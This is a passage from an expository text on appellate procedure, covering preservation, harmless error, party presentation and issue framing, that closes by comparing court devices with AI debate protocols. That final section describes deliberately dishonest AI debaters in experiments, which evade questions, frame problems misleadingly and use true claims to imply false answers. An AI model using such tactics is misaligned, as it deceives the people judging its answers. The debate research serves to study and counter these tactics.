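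The jury in the pump case decides that the pumps met the rating, and the buyer appeals. Its point of error is that the judge wrongly excluded the laboratory's report as hearsay. The buyer cannot add a new test of the other 38 pumps to the record, or rely on a different exception to the hearsay rule if its lawyer raised only the business records exception at trial.

### How closely the appeal court looks

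The standard of review determines how wrong the trial court must have been before the appeal court will intervene. Appeal judges decide questions of law afresh, without deferring to the trial judge. They overturn a judge's finding of fact only for clear error, so a plausible finding survives even if they would have reached a different one. They review trial-management decisions for abuse of discretion, and uphold those within the range of reasonable choices. A jury's findings are harder still to overturn, since they stand unless no reasonable jury could have made them.

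Appeal courts generally review rulings on evidence for abuse of discretion, but a judge who misunderstands the law has abused that discretion. How closely they review the decision to exclude the pump report therefore depends on the judge's reason for it.

| Judge's reason for excluding the report | Kind of decision | Question on appeal |
|---|---|---|
| The business-records exception never covers outside laboratories | Law | Is this the correct reading of the rule? |
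| The buyer ordered the test for the lawsuit, so it was not routine | Fact | Is this finding clearly wrong? |
| The buyer disclosed the report two days before trial | Management | Was exclusion a reasonable response? |

The buyer's chances are best in the first row, which gives lawyers a reason to present their complaints as errors of law. In the third row, the appeal judges may uphold the ruling even if they would have postponed the trial for a week themselves. They don't have to decide what the best response would have been, but they need to know the trial judge's reason. Mary Jane Bowes, a Pennsylvania appeal judge, explains in *Rule 1925 of the Rules of Appellate Procedure* (2025), a guide for lawyers, that her court needs a written opinion from the trial judge because so many appeals concern abuse of discretion.

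Chapper and Hanson's figures, from appeals decided between 1983 and 1985, broadly fit this pattern. For each kind of error, they divided the number of times the courts found a reversible error of that kind by the number of times defendants alleged one.

| Point raised by the defendant | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Separate convictions for overlapping crimes | 51.9% |
| Interpretation or application of a statute | 19.4% |
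| Instructions to the jury | 9.7% |
| Procedural and discretionary rulings | 7.8% |
| Admission or exclusion of evidence | 7.7% |
| Too little evidence to convict | 5.8% |

The two kinds of point that did best are mainly questions of law, but Chapper and Hanson did not test whether the standard of review caused the differences. The points that defendants raised most often generally did worst, perhaps because lawyers add a complaint about evidence to almost any appeal. The figure for statutes rests on only six successes.

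### When the error made no difference

Even if the appeal judges decide that the trial judge misread the exception, the buyer may still lose the appeal. Under the harmless-error rule, a court does not overturn a result because of a mistake that probably made no difference to it. In most civil appeals, the appellant has to show that the mistake mattered. Case notes in OregonLaws' *Rule 103. Rulings on evidence* include a medical malpractice suit in which the trial court wrongly admitted a treatise as evidence. The error was harmless because the treatise only repeated what witnesses had told the jury.

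In the prime-number debate, the decision on the last subclaim settled the whole question. But an appellant who wins on a point of error must still win a second argument about the rest of the trial.

For the pumps, the answer depends on what else the jury heard. If three of the buyer's engineers testified that the pumps could not hold 10 bar for an hour, a report saying the same probably would not have changed the verdict. But if the report was the only test independent of the parties, and the seller's lawyer told the jury in closing that no independent test supported the buyer, the error looks serious and the court would probably order a new trial.

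To tell which of these happened, the appeal judges must read the testimony of all the engineers and the closing arguments. A three-page argument about hearsay can require them to read hundreds of pages of transcript. In *Kotteakos v. United States* (1946), the Supreme Court held that judges must ask whether the error itself had a substantial influence on the result, not just whether the remaining evidence could support the verdict. The preservation rule and the standards of review reduce the appeal court's work, but the harmless-error rule adds some back to avoid a more expensive second trial.

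An appeal court can leave the hearsay question undecided by holding that, even if the trial judge was wrong about the report, the mistake was harmless. This settles the pump case with less work, but it gives no guidance to the next judge who has to rule on a laboratory report.

Judging errors one at a time can also understate the harm they did together. Suppose the judge wrongly excluded the report and cut short the buyer's questioning of the seller's engineer. Either mistake might have been harmless alone, because the buyer could have used the report or the questioning to cast doubt on the engineer's test. Without both, the buyer had no good way to challenge it. American courts can consider the cumulative effect of errors raised as separate points.

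### How many points to raise

Lawyers have long advised one another to appeal on only a few points. In *Jones v. Barnes* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of a client who wanted his lawyer to raise more. A New York jury had convicted David Barnes of robbing a man at knifepoint, and Barnes sent his state-assigned appeal lawyer, Michael Melinger, a list of points to raise. Melinger rejected most of them because he thought that they would not win a new trial and that the record contained no evidence for them. He suggested seven others, argued three of those, and submitted a brief that Barnes had written. Barnes lost and later claimed that Melinger had denied him proper legal help.

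The Supreme Court reversed a federal appeals court's ruling that a lawyer must argue every reasonable point the client insists on. Chief Justice Burger, writing for six justices, held that an appointed lawyer may use professional judgment to drop weaker points. He noted that courts often limited the length of briefs and allowed as little as 15 minutes for oral argument. He also quoted Justice Jackson, who wrote in 1951 that "Legal contentions, like the currency, depreciate through over-issue". Jackson thought that appeal judges were initially receptive to a claim that a lower court had made a mistake, but became less so with each mistake alleged.

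Ruggero Aldisert, a federal appeals judge who wrote widely about advocacy, was sceptical of any brief with more than three issues, according to *Effective appellate briefs* (Morrison, 2018). He also wrote that a long list of points made him presume that none had merit, although a lawyer could overcome the presumption.

Justice Brennan, dissenting with Justice Marshall, agreed that selecting a few points was good advice but thought the client should be free to reject it. He observed that a lawyer on a flat fee saves time by dropping points and may want to keep the good opinion of judges and prosecutors. He also had more confidence than Burger that appeal judges could recognise a good argument among weaker ones.

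A numerical example illustrates this last disagreement. Suppose a lawyer has one point with a 20% chance of success, another with 10%, and ten weak ones with 1% each, all independent. Arguing only the best two gives a 28% chance of winning on at least one. Arguing all twelve raises that chance to 35% if the judges consider each point on its merits, as Brennan expected. If the long list makes the judges so sceptical that the two best points lose half their chance, it falls to 23%. Either way, the judges have to consider twelve points instead of two, and the appellant does not pay for their time.

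The little evidence available does not support the advice to raise only a few points. Morrison and Darby (2019), in *Testing — and Mostly Rejecting — the Folk Wisdom of the Effective Appellate Brief*, examined every case that produced an opinion in 2016 in one federal appeals court, the Eighth Circuit. According to the results quoted in SoCal Appellate's *Does appellate folk wisdom hold up?* (2018), the number of issues had no statistically significant relation to success. Morrison concluded that lawyers should feel free to argue as many or as few issues as they like.

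The study does not fully support this conclusion. Lawyers choose how many points to raise after reviewing the case, so a long list may come from a trial full of mistakes or from a lawyer with no strong points. These two kinds of case could offset each other in the data and hide real harm from adding weak points. The study also covers only one court in one year.

Studies of brief length face the same difficulty. Sisk and Heise studied civil appeals in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, while the federal courts were considering cutting the word limit for briefs from 14,000 to 12,500. Fox Rothschild's *Appellate Brief Brevity and Success on Appeal* (2015) quotes their finding that longer briefs by appellants were strongly correlated with success. *Inputs and Outputs on Appeal* (Samaha, Heise and Sisk, 2020) looked at three federal appeals courts and again found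 no evidence that short briefs persuade better. Neither result shows that raising more points helps, because a long brief may argue one point thoroughly.

There is even less data on judges' time. These studies measured results, and none recorded how many hours an appeal judge spends on each extra point. Each one must take some time, but how much probably depends on whether it is a question of law that a judge can answer in an afternoon or a claim of harm that requires reading the transcript.

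### Pennsylvania's waiver rule

Pennsylvania went beyond advice and punished appellants for listing too many errors. Under the state's Rule 1925(b), a trial judge can order the appellant to file a concise statement of the errors it intends to raise. The judge then writes an opinion explaining only those rulings. In *Eiser*, this could have spared the judge from explaining more than 150 orders, most of which nobody wanted to challenge.

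In 1998 the state's Supreme Court held that an appellant who receives such an order automatically loses any point left out of the statement. Lawyers had 14 days to file it, sometimes without a trial transcript, so the safest course was to list everything.

In *Kanter v. Epstein* (2004), a dispute between lawyers over a referral fee, the trial court ordered the two defendants to pay $431,000 plus $645,000 in punitive damages. One defendant listed 49 issues on appeal and the other 55 (Superior Court of Pennsylvania, 2020), although the rules for briefs ordinarily allowed 15 lines, and at most a page, for stating the questions. The trial judge wrote 85 pages and still could not address every issue. The Superior Court, Pennsylvania's intermediate appeals court, concluded that the defendants meant to overwhelm the courts and threw out both appeals. The defendants lost any chance to contest the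 award, even on any issues that had merit.

Other trial judges then asked for the same penalty. One judge urged the dismissal of an appeal against a hospital because the statement ran to 27 pages and 107 numbered paragraphs, according to a press report reproduced by the law firm Kline & Specter (2024). In another report that the firm reproduces, Gary Green, the appeal lawyer in a criminal case, asked how many points a lawyer who saw 180 errors was "supposed to ditch", since he would waive every point he dropped for brevity.

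In *Eiser*, the trial judge took more than a year to write an opinion, then suggested that the plaintiffs had waived all 24 of their issues by raising too many. The Superior Court considered two and treated the others as waived. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania sent the case back for the Superior Court to consider the eight issues that the plaintiffs had argued. The lead opinion, which three of the seven justices supported, distinguished long statements from vague ones. A judge cannot write an opinion without knowing what the appellant objects to, but a long list only makes the work harder. Waiver is therefore possible when the appellant lists a huge number of issues in bad faith.

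The tobacco companies had proposed a simpler test, under which an appellant would break the rule by listing points it did not intend to argue. The lead opinion rejected this because lawyers may drop points for good reasons. They may have written the list before seeing the transcript, or the trial judge's opinion may have persuaded them that a point was hopeless. In the second case the procedure has worked, because the judge's explanation has narrowed the appeal.

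A 2007 amendment to Rule 1925 gave appellants at least 21 days to file their statement of errors and made clear that the number of errors alone is not a ground for waiver if the statement is concise and the points are neither frivolous nor repetitive. The Legal Intelligencer (2014) attributes the change largely to a wish to undo decisions like *Kanter*. Bowes reports that an eleven-page, 23-paragraph statement survived in a complex suit against Johnson & Johnson, but that an appellant who made 87 claims and included flippant remarks about the judicial process was found to have waived them. The Superior Court of Pennsylvania in *S.K. v. C.K* (2022) still quoted the old warning against an "outrageous" number of issues, but the citations collected in Go Syfert's *Eiser v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp* include decisions from May and June 2026 in which the same court refused to find waiver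 based on the number of issues.

Stating an error too briefly is still risky. Bowes explains that a defendant convicted of several crimes who claims only that the evidence was insufficient will usually lose the point for not naming the crime and the element in dispute. The pump buyer would run the same risk if it wrote only that "the court made errors about the evidence".

### Errors that nobody raised

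If the buyer's lawyer had accepted the hearsay objection without argument, the appeal court would normally leave the exclusion alone, even if it was plainly wrong and decided the case. The main exception is plain error. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 103, reproduced in Florida Justice's *FRE 103 Rulings on Evidence*, a court may act on a plain error affecting a substantial right even if nobody preserved the point. In criminal cases, *United States v. Olano* (1993) requires an obvious error that affected the defendant's substantial rights, which usually means it affected the outcome. Even then, the appeal court should correct the error only if it seriously damages the fairness, integrity or public reputation of the courts. Civil litigants rarely succeed with plain error arguments.

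Parties also cannot waive the limits on the kinds of case a federal court may hear. In *Capron v. Van Noorden* (1804), a plaintiff who had chosen to sue in federal court lost at trial, then argued on appeal that the papers did not show the court had power over the case. The Supreme Court agreed and set aside the judgment against him. Appeal courts can raise such defects themselves, but they leave most other points to the parties.

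A timely objection is often easy to answer, which helps justify the preservation rule even when the error is clear. If the buyer forgot to object to hearsay in the seller's evidence, the seller had no reason to bring in the person who wrote it. If the buyer had objected, that person might have testified the next morning. An appeal court that accepted the objection two years later would force a new trial over something the parties could have fixed in a day. It would also reward lawyers who noticed a mistake and kept quiet, hoping to use it if they lost, as some English defendants did with defective pleadings in the 1850s.

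The rule also brings cases to an end. Few long trials are free of mistakes, and without the rule a new lawyer could search the transcript for errors that everyone had missed. When the Supreme Court took up Barnes's case, Burger counted at least 26 judges who had already considered his claims.

These reasons do not justify every application of the rule. In Pennsylvania, Bowes notes, an appellant who first raises a point in the Rule 1925(b) statement waives it even if the trial judge discusses it in the opinion. In that case the judge has already addressed the point, and the appeal court has the explanation it needs. The remaining justification is that the trial judge no longer has the power to correct the mistake once the appeal has begun.

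When a lawyer chooses the wrong points to appeal, the client suffers the consequences and may not have known there was a choice to make. People convicted of crimes have some protection. If a Pennsylvania defence lawyer fails to file the statement of errors, the appeal court can send the case back, sometimes with a new lawyer. A defendant whose lawyer argued three points and dropped a better fourth is in a weaker position, because *Jones v. Barnes* treats choosing the points as a matter of professional judgment. Justice Blackmun, who agreed only with the result, wanted federal courts to remain open to reasonable constitutional claims that a client had insisted on and the lawyer had refused to raise.

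As a party to a civil suit, the buyer of the pumps has no constitutional right to a competent lawyer. It can sue its lawyer for failing to make the offer of proof, but it must then normally show that it would have won if the lawyer had made it. Another court would have to hear the engineers and decide how much pressure the pumps could hold.

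## How parties frame and choose the issues

The buyer's lawyer chose which errors to appeal, and the appeal judges would normally rule only on those. American courts call this party presentation, the principle that the parties, not the court, choose the issues.

Control over the question can decide a case. A panel that votes on each issue can reach the opposite outcome from one that votes on the result, as with the three judges in the worker's suit. American appeal judges usually vote on the result. In *National Mutual Insurance v. Tidewater* (1949), the Supreme Court upheld a statute even though a majority of the justices rejected each of the two arguments for it.

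### Party presentation and its exceptions

The Supreme Court's *Greenlaw v. United States* (2008) shows how far the principle can go. Michael Greenlaw, a member of a Minneapolis drug gang, was sentenced to 442 months in prison. The trial judge had given him 10 years for a second gun offence that carried a minimum of 25. Prosecutors objected but did not appeal. Greenlaw did, arguing that his sentence was too long. The appeals court rejected all his arguments, noticed the judge's mistake and ordered another 15 years.

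The Supreme Court set that decision aside. Under a long-standing rule, an appeals court may not change a judgment to benefit a party that did not appeal. Justice Ginsburg wrote that a defendant who knows he risks a longer sentence can adjust his arguments or try to negotiate an end to both sides' appeals. Congress had also left it to senior government lawyers to decide whether to appeal a sentence. The Court had applied the rule to an obvious error as early as 1865. The appellants in that case complained that their award was too small. The law entitled them to nothing, but they kept the award because their opponent had not appealed.

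Justice Alito, dissenting, saw the rule as a habit that courts had created and could therefore depart from. He thought appeals courts should have discretion to correct grave errors and could ask for more briefs if they needed them. Justice Breyer agreed that appeals courts had this discretion but thought the court had misused it in this case. He saw no great injustice in releasing Greenlaw at about 62 instead of 77.

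In *United States v. Sineneng-Smith* (2020), the Supreme Court reviewed a case in which the appeals judges had replaced the defendant's argument with one of their own. Evelyn Sineneng-Smith, an immigration consultant, had charged clients more than $6,000 each for applications that she knew could not put them on a path to lawful residence. A jury convicted her of encouraging people to stay in the country illegally. She argued that the law did not cover her conduct, and that if it did, it violated her own right to free speech.

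The appeals judges invited three outside organisations to argue instead that the law was "overbroad", meaning that it restricted too much speech by other people. They gave the organisations 20 minutes at the new hearing and her lawyer 10. They then struck down the law as overbroad. All nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the appeals judges had gone too far, and they sent the case back for a decision on the arguments the parties had made.

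Ginsburg described the principle as "supple, not ironclad". Courts may reinterpret badly labelled filings by people without lawyers, or correct a party's obvious miscalculation of a deadline. The Supreme Court sometimes asks for extra briefs, and the opinion lists examples from 2015 to 2020. Some were about whether the Court could hear the case, and one was about whether there was a narrower way to resolve it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that had filed a brief against the law, observed that the Court decided Sineneng-Smith's case without relying on either party's arguments about free speech.

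In *Clark v. Sweeney* (2025), the Supreme Court applied the principle to a prisoner's case. During Jeremiah Sweeney's murder trial, a juror visited the crime scene on his own and told the other jurors. The lawyers agreed to dismiss him and continue with eleven jurors, who convicted Sweeney. Sweeney later claimed that his lawyer had been incompetent for not asking whether the visit had influenced the others. The appeals court ordered a new trial on a ground Sweeney had never raised, the combined failures of the juror, the judge and the lawyer. The Supreme Court reversed without a hearing, noting that the state had never had a chance to respond to that theory.

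Six months later, the Supreme Court ruled against the same appeals court again in *Margolin v. NAIJ* (2026). An association of immigration judges had challenged a rule requiring judges to get a supervisor's approval for public speeches about their work. The association conceded that Congress had sent most workplace complaints by federal employees to an administrative board, and argued only that this complaint was of a different kind. The appeals court rejected that argument but ordered the trial court to investigate whether the board still worked as Congress had intended, since the board lacked enough members to act. The justices objected that this turned a question about the association's claims into one about every federal employee's claims.

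The concession in *Margolin* was about the law, which parties cannot normally settle by agreement. But it matched the Supreme Court's precedents, so, unlike in the 1917 railway case, the parties were not asking the Court to decide a fictitious dispute.

### Should judges raise issues themselves?

One reason to let courts raise issues themselves is that both parties may have the law wrong. In *U.S. National Bank of Oregon v. Independent Insurance Agents* (1993), both sides had argued about the meaning of a 1916 banking statute without asking whether it was still in force. The appeals court raised the question, received extra briefs and concluded that Congress had repealed the statute in 1918. The Supreme Court disagreed about the repeal but held that the appeals court was right to ask, because otherwise parties could make a court interpret a law that did not exist.

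The other main reason is that lawyers differ in skill. In *Party presentation*, a 2025 commentary on *Clark*, Little argues that judges have always kept the power to prevent a miscarriage of justice when one side's lawyer misses a serious point. Sweeney, who was serving life plus 30 years, complained that his lawyer had missed something. Little accepts a presumption against judges raising new issues but thinks *Clark* treats it too much like an absolute rule.

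But if no party has argued a point, no party has tested it. In the Oregon bank case, the Supreme Court held that the appeals court was right to ask its question but had answered it wrongly. The statute was still in force, and the apparent repeal came from misplaced quotation marks. The overbreadth theory that the appeals judges introduced in Sineneng-Smith's case also failed. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), a defendant convicted under the same law made the argument himself, and the Court rejected it seven to two.

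Judges also become less neutral when they raise an issue themselves. A judge who finds a winning argument for one side has done that side's legal work and must then evaluate it. Sineneng-Smith's lawyer adopted the judges' theory without elaboration, as any lawyer would have, so only the prosecutor was likely to challenge it. Judges can also influence the result by choosing which issue to decide.

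If a court invites both sides to file further briefs on an argument it has raised, the argument gets tested and neither side is surprised by it. Little concedes that the surprise in *Clark* was unfair to the state. Further briefing does less for neutrality, because the losing side still knows that the argument came from the court. German procedure accepts this drawback. Under section 139 of the Code of Civil Procedure, a judge must point out an important matter that a party has overlooked and let the parties comment before relying on it. If the pump seller forgot to mention that the buyer had accepted the goods, a German judge might ask about it, while an American judge would usually leave it to the seller's lawyer.

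When the parties agree on a point, a court can also appoint someone to argue the other side. By the time Greenlaw's case reached the Supreme Court, the government had conceded that the appeals court was wrong to lengthen his sentence, so the Court invited a private lawyer, Jay Jorgensen, to defend the judgment.

### Framing the question on appeal

A party that asks the US Supreme Court to hear its case must open its petition with the questions it wants answered, which should be short and not argumentative (Rule 14.1(a)). The Court considers only those questions and any that they fairly include. In *Yee v. City of Escondido* (1992), the owners of mobile-home parks asked whether a rent-control law amounted to a physical seizure of their land. They also wanted to argue that the law regulated the land so strictly that the city owed them compensation. The Court refused to consider this argument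 because it raised a related question that was not part of the one they had asked.

Lawyers still find ways to argue in the question. The question the Supreme Court accepted in *Greenlaw* began by quoting the Court's 1937 description of the cross-appeal rule as "inveterate and certain". A prosecutor might have asked whether an appeals court must leave an illegally short sentence in place because the government filed no appeal. Both are accurate, but the first emphasizes the rule and the second emphasizes the sentencing error. Ginsburg's opinion used the 1937 phrase three times, but this does not show that the petition's wording influenced her, since any lawyer researching the rule would have found the phrase.

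The justices can also add questions. In *Philippines v. Pimentel* (2008), the Supreme Court told the parties to argue both the question in the petition and whether the Philippines had any right to appeal, since the trial court had already dismissed it from the case.

Political scientists disagree about how often the justices answer questions that the parties did not ask. McGuire and Palmer (1995), in *Issue Fluidity on the U.S. Supreme Court*, examined the term that began in 1988 and found that the justices had changed the issues in roughly half of the cases they fully considered. This figure includes both answering new questions and ignoring questions that the parties had asked. Ignoring a question is often harmless, because a court that decides a case on one ground may not need to discuss another.

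Epstein, Segal and Johnson (1996), in *The Claim of Issue Creation on the U.S. Supreme Court*, dispute McGuire and Palmer's finding that, in a "significant minority" of cases, the Court decides issues the parties did not raise. They checked the parties' briefs and found the supposedly new issue in at least one of them in virtually every case. They attribute the original result to how McGuire and Palmer collected their data. McGuire and Palmer (1996) replied in *Issues, Agendas, and Decision Making on the Supreme Court*, which examines 25 years of opinions and again concludes that the justices were often willing to resolve questions the parties had not formally presented.

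Both findings can be true, because a party can discuss a point in its brief without listing it as a formal question under Rule 14.1(a). Epstein and colleagues have the better measure of whether the justices invent issues, because the other side usually had some chance to answer a point raised in a brief. Maryland did not have that chance in *Clark*. But McGuire and Palmer's result still matters to a lawyer who wants to control the question, because the formal wording seems to restrict the justices less than the rule suggests.

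### Agreeing to the facts that decide the question

A stipulation usually binds the parties who sign it, so it can determine which question a court answers. In *Christian Legal Society v. Martinez* (2010), a student group at Hastings, a public law school, required members to sign a statement of faith and excluded people in same-sex relationships. The school refused to recognise the group, so it could not receive funding or use official channels to publicise events. The group sued, arguing that the refusal violated its freedoms of speech, association and religion.

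The school had a written policy that banned discrimination on listed grounds, including religion and sexual orientation. But during the lawsuit, the two sides stipulated that the school required every recognised group to let any student join or seek office, whatever the student's status or beliefs. This "all-comers" policy was easier to defend because, under the written policy, a political club could arguably turn away students who disagreed with it while a religious club could not. The all-comers policy applied to both, so a Democratic club would have to admit Republicans.

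The society may have thought judges would find the all-comers policy absurd, but five justices found it reasonable and viewpoint-neutral. When it tried to attack the written policy instead, Ginsburg, writing for the majority, held the society to the stipulation. Holding parties to their stipulations protects the other side, which stops collecting evidence about a point once both parties have agreed on it. The Court left open whether the school had used the all-comers policy as a pretext for targeting the society, and a lower court then held that the society had not preserved that argument.

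Alito, joined by three other justices, objected in dissent that the majority was judging a policy the school had not applied when it turned the group down in 2004. At the time, the school cited its written policy. The all-comers version first appeared in the dean's testimony the next year, after the lawsuit had begun. The stipulation, signed in December 2005, described the policy in the present tense, so Alito did not take it as evidence of the policy in 2004. He also pointed out that the school had recognised other groups whose rules restricted membership.

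The disagreement was partly about how to read one sentence in a stipulation. If the all-comers policy was in force in 2004, the society chose a weak basis for its case. If the school adopted the policy later, the parties had agreed to a true statement about 2005, and the Court used it to judge a decision made in 2004.

### Conceding a point to keep evidence out

The seller in the injured worker's suit may save money by admitting the defect if doing so keeps its managers' emails from the jury. For a rough calculation, suppose the seller has a 20% chance of persuading the jury that the pump was sound, and a winning worker would receive $500,000 from jurors who had read the emails and $300,000 from jurors who had not. Leaving aside the dispute over causation, the seller expects to pay $400,000 if it contests the defect and $300,000 if it concedes.

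The seller should concede the defect unless its chance of winning on that issue is above 40%. A seller with a 35% chance would therefore admit a defect that it might honestly doubt, so the admission is weak evidence that the pump was defective. The jury also loses the information in the emails, though they might have angered jurors without helping them assess the worker's injuries.

Trucking companies often use a version of this tactic. An employer is normally liable for its driver's careless driving, so many defendants admit this responsibility at the start. In *Diaz v. Carcamo* (2011), a California company did so, but the trial judge still let the injured woman claim that it had been careless in employing the driver, and the jury heard about his poor record. The jury assigned 35% of the blame to the company for its own conduct, 20% to its driver and 45% to another motorist. The state's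 Supreme Court set the judgment aside, holding that the company's admission made the hiring claim unnecessary. At a new trial, the other motorist might well bear a larger share of the blame, since the jury would no longer assign a separate share to the company.

### Asserting too many claims

A party can try to overwhelm its opponent with questions instead of narrowing the question. This is especially easy in patent cases. A patent ends with a list of numbered claims (a different sense of "claim" from the one used so far), each defining something that others may not make, use or sell without permission. One patent on the pump's seal might contain 30 claims, many nearly identical. The seller only has to show that a competitor infringed one of them, while the competitor must find an answer to each.

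In *In re Katz Interactive Call Processing Patent Litigation* (2011), the owner of 31 patents on automated telephone services asserted 1,975 claims from them against 165 defendants. The trial judge limited the owner to 40 claims against each group of related companies, and to 16 after the parties had exchanged evidence. The total across all defendants could not exceed 64. The owner could add a claim by showing that it raised a question of infringement or validity that the selected claims did not. The owner made no such showing and argued that the limits took away its property without a fair hearing. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, upheld the limits.

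An advisory council to the Federal Circuit published a model order in 2013, and the federal court in eastern Texas, then one of the busiest for patent suits, adopted the same numerical limits. The order also limits how many earlier patents and publications, called prior art references, the accused company can use to argue that the invention was not new.

| | Patent owner's claims | Accused company's references |
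|---|---|---|
| First selection | 10 per patent, 32 in total | 12 per patent, 40 in total |
| Final selection, before expert reports | 5 per patent, 16 in total | 6 per patent, 20 in total |

Limiting both sides matters because the work depends on the number of claim-reference pairs. Comparing 32 claims with 40 references could require 1,280 comparisons, while comparing 16 with 20 requires at most 320. If the court capped only the claims, the accused company could still attack each of the 16 with hundreds of references.

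How much the patent owner loses by dropping claims depends on how different the claims are. Suppose each claim has a 10% chance of success. If the claims are independent, the owner has an 81% chance of winning on at least one of 16 claims and is almost certain to win on at least one of 100. But claims in one patent describe versions of the same invention and usually succeed or fail together, so dropping the other 84 may make very little difference. The judge in *Katz* assumed that the claims overlapped and left the owner to identify any exceptions. This is reasonable, since the owner knows its patents best, but the owner has to choose claims before it has seen all the evidence about the defendants' products.

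Dropping a claim can be permanent. A final judgment generally prevents a party from suing the same opponent again over the same products, even on patent claims it left out. When the patent owner in *Katz* objected to this, the Federal Circuit replied that the owner could have protected any claim that raised a separate question. A patent owner can usually still assert dropped claims against other companies. A defendant may therefore want a ruling that the dropped claims are invalid, but courts often refuse because the parties no longer have a live dispute about them.

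### The dispute that pleadings leave out

Some scholars of dispute resolution object to an earlier step, pleading, because it defines a dispute in binary, backward-looking terms, as whether the defendant violated the plaintiff's rights in the past. A court needs such a question because it could not investigate every grievance between two companies. But the question may hide a better solution, which the parties can find only by widening the dispute again.

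In the pump suit, the pleaded issue is whether the pumps met the rating in March, but the buyer may care mainly about having pumps that work next winter. If replacing the seals would cost the seller $10,000 and make the pumps worth $40,000 more to the buyer, a deal to replace them would give the companies $30,000 to divide, whoever is right about March. They would find that deal faster by talking about the seals than by exchanging evidence about the rating. Similarly, the brothers in Walker and Thibaut's experiment did better with a package because it let them trade things they valued differently.

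This objection applies mainly to settlement. If the companies cannot agree, a judge still needs a question with a definite answer, and the question of what would suit both companies next winter does not have one.

### When framing misleads

A party that chooses its strongest ground does nothing wrong, even if it ignores everything else. The framing misleads if the judge can answer the question correctly and still reach the wrong result. One way to check is to ask whether the answer would still settle the case if the judge knew what the question left out. The seller might propose any of these:

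| Seller's proposed question | What it leaves out | Would the answer settle the case? |
|---|---|---|
| Does "rated to 10 bar" mean a brief peak? | How the pumps performed in continuous use | Yes, if the answer is yes and nobody disputes the one-minute test |
| Did the buyer's careless installation burst the six pumps? | Whether the installation was careless | No, it assumes a disputed fact |
| Did each pump hold 10 bar for a minute at the factory? | What the contract requires | No, even if the answer is yes |
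| All forty pumps being the same model, did the six tested pumps meet the rating? | The seller changed its steel supplier halfway through the batch | No, the tested pumps may not represent the rest |

The first question only picks the stronger ground. The buyer's lawyer should notice what is wrong with the second and third by reading them closely. The third resembles a tactic that dishonest debaters used in the OpenAI experiments, where they offered true subclaims with a misleading implication.

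The fourth is more dangerous because the wording is neutral and the agreed fact is true. The buyer can object only if it knows about the steel. American lawyers may not lie to a court, and they must disclose binding legal authority that hurts their case if the other side hasn't. But they have no general duty to volunteer harmful facts, so unless the buyer asks about suppliers during discovery, the seller's lawyer can let the agreed description stand.

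## Court devices and debate protocols compared

The buyer could not object to the seller's misleading question about the tested pumps because it did not know that the seller had changed its steel supplier. Debate researchers hope to avoid this problem by using two copies of the same model as debaters, so each should know what the other knows. The debate judge is then the only participant who does not understand the subject.

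Irving and colleagues considered legal argument a useful analogy for AI debate, because experts in court explain technical matters to judges and jurors who know nothing about them. They suggested that understanding better when legal arguments lead to the truth would help people design debates. But they also pointed out that their debaters may choose which answer to defend, and both may choose the same one. A lawyer, by contrast, has to argue for the client's side.

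Choosing a position seems to affect how well debaters argue. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) compares models that chose their position with models that were assigned one, and reports the result in its title. The added persuasiveness helps the judge only if the models' beliefs are correct. Most experiments also remove the choice. In their own test, Irving and colleagues assigned one agent to be honest and the other to lie, reasoning that if honesty beats every lie, an agent that learns to play well will be honest. Experimental debates therefore resemble trials more closely than the original proposal does.

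In debate, refuting one of the opponent's points is also enough to win. In court, a seller could offer a factory certificate and an engineer's test, lose the argument about the certificate, and still win the case with the test. A debater who made both points and lost the argument about the certificate would lose the debate. Without this rule, a verdict on one line of argument could not settle the whole debate. The rule also gives debaters a much stronger reason to leave out weak points than appeal lawyers have. Irving and colleagues worried that people would find it unnatural. If a debater makes one emotionally convincing point and one misleading one, a judge who sees through the second may still believe the first. For arguments that combine many pieces of weak evidence, they proposed that debaters state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak piece only if the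 debater overstated that confidence.

The law of evidence is another possible model. Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if its value is substantially outweighed by the danger that it will unfairly prejudice the jury, confuse the issues or waste time. Many exclusionary rules are also meant to protect jurors from predictable mistakes. Designers could train debaters to avoid the kinds of argument that courts exclude, or have a mediator remove them before the debate judge reads the transcript. However, some rules of evidence protect other things, such as the privacy of conversations between lawyers and clients. The people who wrote the rules may also have been wrong about what misleads jurors. And a human mediator may not recognise a misleading argument from a debater who knows far more about the subject.

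### The debate rules of 2020

The OpenAI team's early free-text debates showed why debaters need procedural rules. Besides evading questions, the dishonest debater often broke the problem down in the wrong way, then made individually true claims that led to the wrong answer within that breakdown. If it did this first and well, the honest debater could only attack the other side's account and never got to present its own. The team responded by having both debaters set out their arguments at the same time and in the same form. A plaintiff in court also speaks first, but has less control over how the dispute is broken down because the law supplies the elements of the claim.

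By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano had a set of rules, each written in response to a tactic they had seen. Most of these rules have a rough counterpart in court.

| Debate rule | Tactic it answers | Nearest court device |
|---|---|---|
| Both debaters state an answer and supporting claims | Taking control of the framework | Pleadings |
| Each round covers one claim and one objection to it | Evading questions | The single issue at common law; the point of error |
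| A debater can question a copy of its opponent that has not seen later rounds | Using words in two senses | The rule against departure |
| A debater can dispute whether the claims support the answer | True claims with a misleading implication | Demurrer |
| A debater gives up part of its score to choose the next topic | Raising the same question repeatedly | Costs |

The experiment with handwritten digits suggests that the honest debater wins much more often when the liar must commit to a position. When the classifier saw six pixels, the honest agent won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% if the liar could win with any wrong digit. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2% and 59.7%. A liar who has not committed can wait to see which pixels are revealed and adapt the lie to them.

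Irving and colleagues also describe a debate about where to go on holiday, in which Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice may reply that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. If she switches to Hawaii, she should lose, because Bob has already beaten her first recommendation. Similarly, the common-law rule against departure stopped a man who had first denied that an arbitration award existed from later complaining that it arrived late.

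Debaters can also admit a point by silence, as defendants do under Rule 8(b)(6). In another game that Irving and colleagues designed, two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and each may show the debate judge a single pixel. Alice can assert that a pixel is green without revealing it. Bob can win by revealing the pixel if she is wrong, so he effectively admits her claim if he doesn't. Silence is stronger evidence here than in court, where a party may leave a point alone because contesting it would cost too much.

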